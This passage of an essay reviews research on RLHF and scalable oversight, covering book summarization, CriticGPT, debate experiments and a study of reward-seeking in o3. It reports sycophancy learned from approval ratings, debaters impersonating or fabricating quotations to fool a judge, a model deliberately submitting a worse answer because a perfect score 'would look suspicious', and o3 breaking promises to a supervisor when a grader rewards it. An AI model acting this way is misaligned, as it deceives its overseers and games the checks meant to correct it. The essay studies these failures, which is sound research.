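Training InstructGPT with RLHF made the model worse at some academic language tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in some of GPT-3's original training text to recover most of the loss. OpenAI wrote that the method mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. So RLHF changed what the model did with its abilities more than it added new ones, which is reasonable grounds for calling it alignment. But this doesn't answer Habryka's complaint that unlocking those abilities made them profitable.

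"Safety" is a stronger word than "alignment" and fits this work less well. A model is safer to rely on if it makes things up half as often, but it is less safe if it follows harmful instructions more faithfully, and developers had to do further work to make models refuse. Some critics also argue that a model trained by RL is more dangerous than an equally useful one that only imitates people. Christiano thought this was probably false but was uncertain, and he agreed that a model trained for high ratings will probably look for ways to get them that people wouldn't endorse.

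A mild version of that happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the explanation to a good engineering report on an outage, except that the fault was in the AI's personality. Safety researchers had predicted for years that training on approval would produce this kind of behavior, which by 2025 was also a product defect.

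The safety label has also become more commercially valuable. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win business customers. Amodei told Kahn that when Anthropic started, its founders had no idea how they would make money.

Christiano largely conceded the critics' general point on the podcast in 2023. He said that getting AI to do what people want is part of making the technology work, so anyone who makes AI better at this contributes to every other harm it might cause, including its use by authoritarian governments that would no longer need many people's cooperation. He thought this was a good reason to worry about AI, but he would have stopped nearly all other work in the field before stopping work on alignment.

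## Whether the work led to better supervision of harder tasks

Under Christiano's plan, once AI could learn from simple human judgments, AI assistants would help people judge work they could not judge well alone, and training on those better judgments would produce better systems. Since 2021, researchers have fairly often tested whether AI assistance improves people's judgments, but they have much less often tested whether training on those judgments produces better systems.

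### Summarizing whole novels

The first serious attempt was a 2021 paper on summarizing novels. Six of the seven people who wrote it had worked on the Reddit summaries, and the seventh was Leike. They wanted a task that people find slow to judge. They estimated that collecting feedback on summaries of whole books from people who had read the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

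Wu and colleagues used a program to cut each book into passages, which a version of GPT-3 summarized. The program then joined consecutive summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarized each group. This continued until one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so a few steps could reduce a 100,000-word novel to a few hundred words. The researchers trained a single model to summarize at every level, using supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF.

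At the higher levels, labelers read only the AI's summaries of the parts, so they couldn't tell if those summaries were wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model reported a marriage proposal.

To measure the quality of the final summaries, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. They paid two labelers to read each book, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some of the labelers' summaries also scored 5 or 6, but on average theirs were much better than the model's, which often read like lists of events.

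Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had left open whether mistakes would accumulate this way in recursive reward modeling. More training at the higher levels didn't fix the problem. Models trained only on the first part of each book did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last large model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before.

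People who had not read a book could train a model to summarize it passably, which gives the prediction some limited support. But a fixed program decided how to split the task, and books come in a convenient order, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone could split up the design of a transit system. The AI's help also did no more than save time, since anyone willing to read the novel could have judged the summary without it.

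### Models that point out flaws

The next project tested whether AI could show people something they would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries. One example is a story about a quiet king named Steve who does all the work himself. A summary said it was set in a medieval kingdom, and the helpful criticism was that it takes place in the video game Minecraft.

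Labelers read a summary of one aspect of a long text and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms from a model. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. With help, labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries the model itself had written, up from 54%, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

A labeler who sees eight objections may accept bad ones. To check for this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those shown objections found it 45% of the time. The share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed, so the help was real, but labelers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

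Some of the other findings were less encouraging. The researchers first tried to test the model's help on comparisons, the kind of judgment RLHF usually needs, but found that task harder to work with and switched to finding flaws. They also found signs that the models could recognize a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to warn people. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

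Stephen Casper and others listed people's inability to evaluate difficult work as one of RLHF's fundamental limits in their 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations*. A year later, OpenAI tried to use RLHF to help people evaluate such work better.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded each bug. They then rated several criticisms of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used PPO to train the critic. Inserting the bugs helped because a contractor who already knows where a bug is can easily tell whether a criticism has found it.

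CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs far more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

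The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When people reviewed answers the critic had flagged, with its critiques to help them, they found a substantial problem in 24% of them. In a separate check without the critic, a second labeler gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but flagging suspicious answers is also useful.

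Of the direct successors, CriticGPT best fits the original prediction. It was trained on human comparisons and helped people judge other AI work more accurately. McAleese and colleagues did not go on to train a new model on the assisted judgments and test whether it wrote better code. They thought that would be too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would help. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent new errors into the labels, and they described criticism as only the first step of recursive reward modeling.

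AI review has since become routine at OpenAI. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, described an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's internal code. About 80% of the reactions to it were positive, though that figure is a better measure of whether programmers liked the comments than of whether the comments were right. Trębacz also warned that programmers might rely on it too much and that models might learn to get past it. In a post with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argued for using it because AI systems were writing more code than people could thoroughly check, a reason that could have come from the 2018 proposals.

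### Models a hundred times too small

Christiano says his big miscalculation was expecting debate and splitting up tasks to produce interesting results with models about 100 times too small.

Saunders and colleagues asked models to revise their own summaries in response to criticism. The largest models improved their summaries, while the small ones got little or no benefit. The researchers believed that models had only recently become large enough to criticize realistic work. CriticGPT, which helped experienced programmers, belonged to the GPT-4 family.

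The mistake weakens the case for starting so early, because for several years no model was good enough for the more advanced methods, no matter how well RLHF worked.

### Debate with people as judges

By 2026 the models were good enough for a fair test of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew much about. One subject was supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes these never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

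Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. A comparison group got a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. This comparison was meant to resemble ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the answer a person is judging.

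After reading a debate, participants chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The gain from debate was probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so people who were merely confused by the arguments and began to guess would also have improved. With only about 90 people in the group, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Better evidence comes from another group, who read debates before discussing them with one another. Their score rose from 52% to 63%, although this gain was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The discussion afterward added nothing. Debate probably does help people, but they still got about four in ten answers wrong.

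Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates they had read. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more varied panels, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

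These results are a problem for the original plan, which left most of the judging to a model. If debate helps people but not the models that stand in for them, it will be much less useful for training.

### Training on the outcome of debates

Carro and colleagues used finished models and did not train any debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RL from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the judging.) Their judge was a weaker language model that they kept fixed throughout training. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the effects of training.

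One model solved the problem in a role called Alice and criticized the solution in a role called Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model without Bob and a third directly on the correct answers.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, the same pattern as in the over-optimized summaries of 2020. Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

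With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and so did Alice. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for the copy trained on correct answers. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

The gain of two percentage points is small. Accuracy staying near its peak matters more, because nobody can tell when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

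Debate needed a lot of help to work, though. In early runs, Bob won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favored. The researchers had to limit Bob to 150 words, and they think that without such limits, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more accurate.

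In a separate test, Bob earned rewards for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. Bob learned this only slowly, even though another test showed that the model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The truth had no great advantage here, although Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others the same year, in which debate training improved accuracy but exploitation of the judge got worse. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the model could already solve most of them, which may explain the different result. Two experiments on mathematics are limited evidence, and disputes about city planning, unlike math problems, don't have a numerical answer that someone can check.

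Debate also seems to need a critic who knows more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate as a way of labeling answers for training. As Kenton and colleagues summarize their result, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling good answers from bad. That condition should usually hold when people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. But Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four kinds of oversight in games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. This fits Christiano's hope that such methods would work somewhat beyond human level, but not without limit.

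### The old failures in newer models

Some recent failures are harder to notice than the faked grasp of 2017 and the over-optimized summaries of 2020, which were easy to spot once someone looked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported, in which a model obtained correct answers it was not supposed to have, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

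Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model does good work because people want it or because it is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work in training. The behavior is usually the same either way, so they changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

They started with trivial matters of style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks in a computer program, where neither choice is better. They had a language model generate thousands of memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of the model under study trained on documents in which graders reward double quotation marks and OpenAI's leaders want single ones. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each side wanted and never showed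 an AI acting on it. If *R* is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants double, leaders want single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, leaders want double})$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the leaders has a gap of −100. The method sets the two against each other because a model told only about the grader's taste might respond as if everyone shared it. For most results, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds before calculating the gap, so that they could compare features with very different starting rates. They tested the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it identified the right group in most cases.

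They then applied it to versions without safety training from four stages of the training run for OpenAI's o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little across versions.

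In the most striking test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
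|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

This is not direct evidence against RLHF, because the grader in these documents was a program that scores code, not a reward model trained on people's judgments. All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and training on invented documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations for the trend and found that none explained it well.

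The result still matters for the plan, which relied on improving the judge. A model that keeps its promises only when it thinks the grader values honesty would look excellent to a better judge, but might behave quite differently when nobody was judging. Hubinger raised this problem, called inner alignment, in 2020, and none of the experiments with critics or debate shows that better judging would prevent it.

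### Would it have happened anyway?

The later experiments relied on the early work to very different degrees. Wu and colleagues followed the 2020 training procedure closely. CriticGPT used a pipeline similar to ChatGPT's, with the same contractors and much of the same data. But Saunders and colleagues trained their critics only on written examples, without a reward model or RL, and the critics still gave useful help. Carro and colleagues could run their debates by prompting a finished commercial model. Kenton and colleagues used RL, but their judge was an ordinary language model and they collected no human comparisons.

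These projects also could not have begun until capable language models existed. Companies would probably have developed RLHF for chatbots soon anyway, and safety researchers could then have used it, as McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT's pipeline. If so, the early work made little difference to when the 2026 experiments became possible.

The early work probably helped the first attempts to supervise harder tasks more than it helped later ones. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Christiano's team already had trained labelers, working software and several years of experience with what goes wrong. By the time he left at the start of 2021, the team had begun work on tasks in which people needed AI help with the smaller parts. A team starting from nothing might have needed another year or two to get that far.

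The early team also included people who wanted to work on supervising harder tasks. Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, later helped write the papers on book summaries, critiques and CriticGPT. A company that only wanted a better chatbot could have hired more expert labelers when ordinary ones began to miss mistakes, which would have been enough for some time. It would have had much less reason to study, in 2021, how people could judge a summary of a book they had not read.
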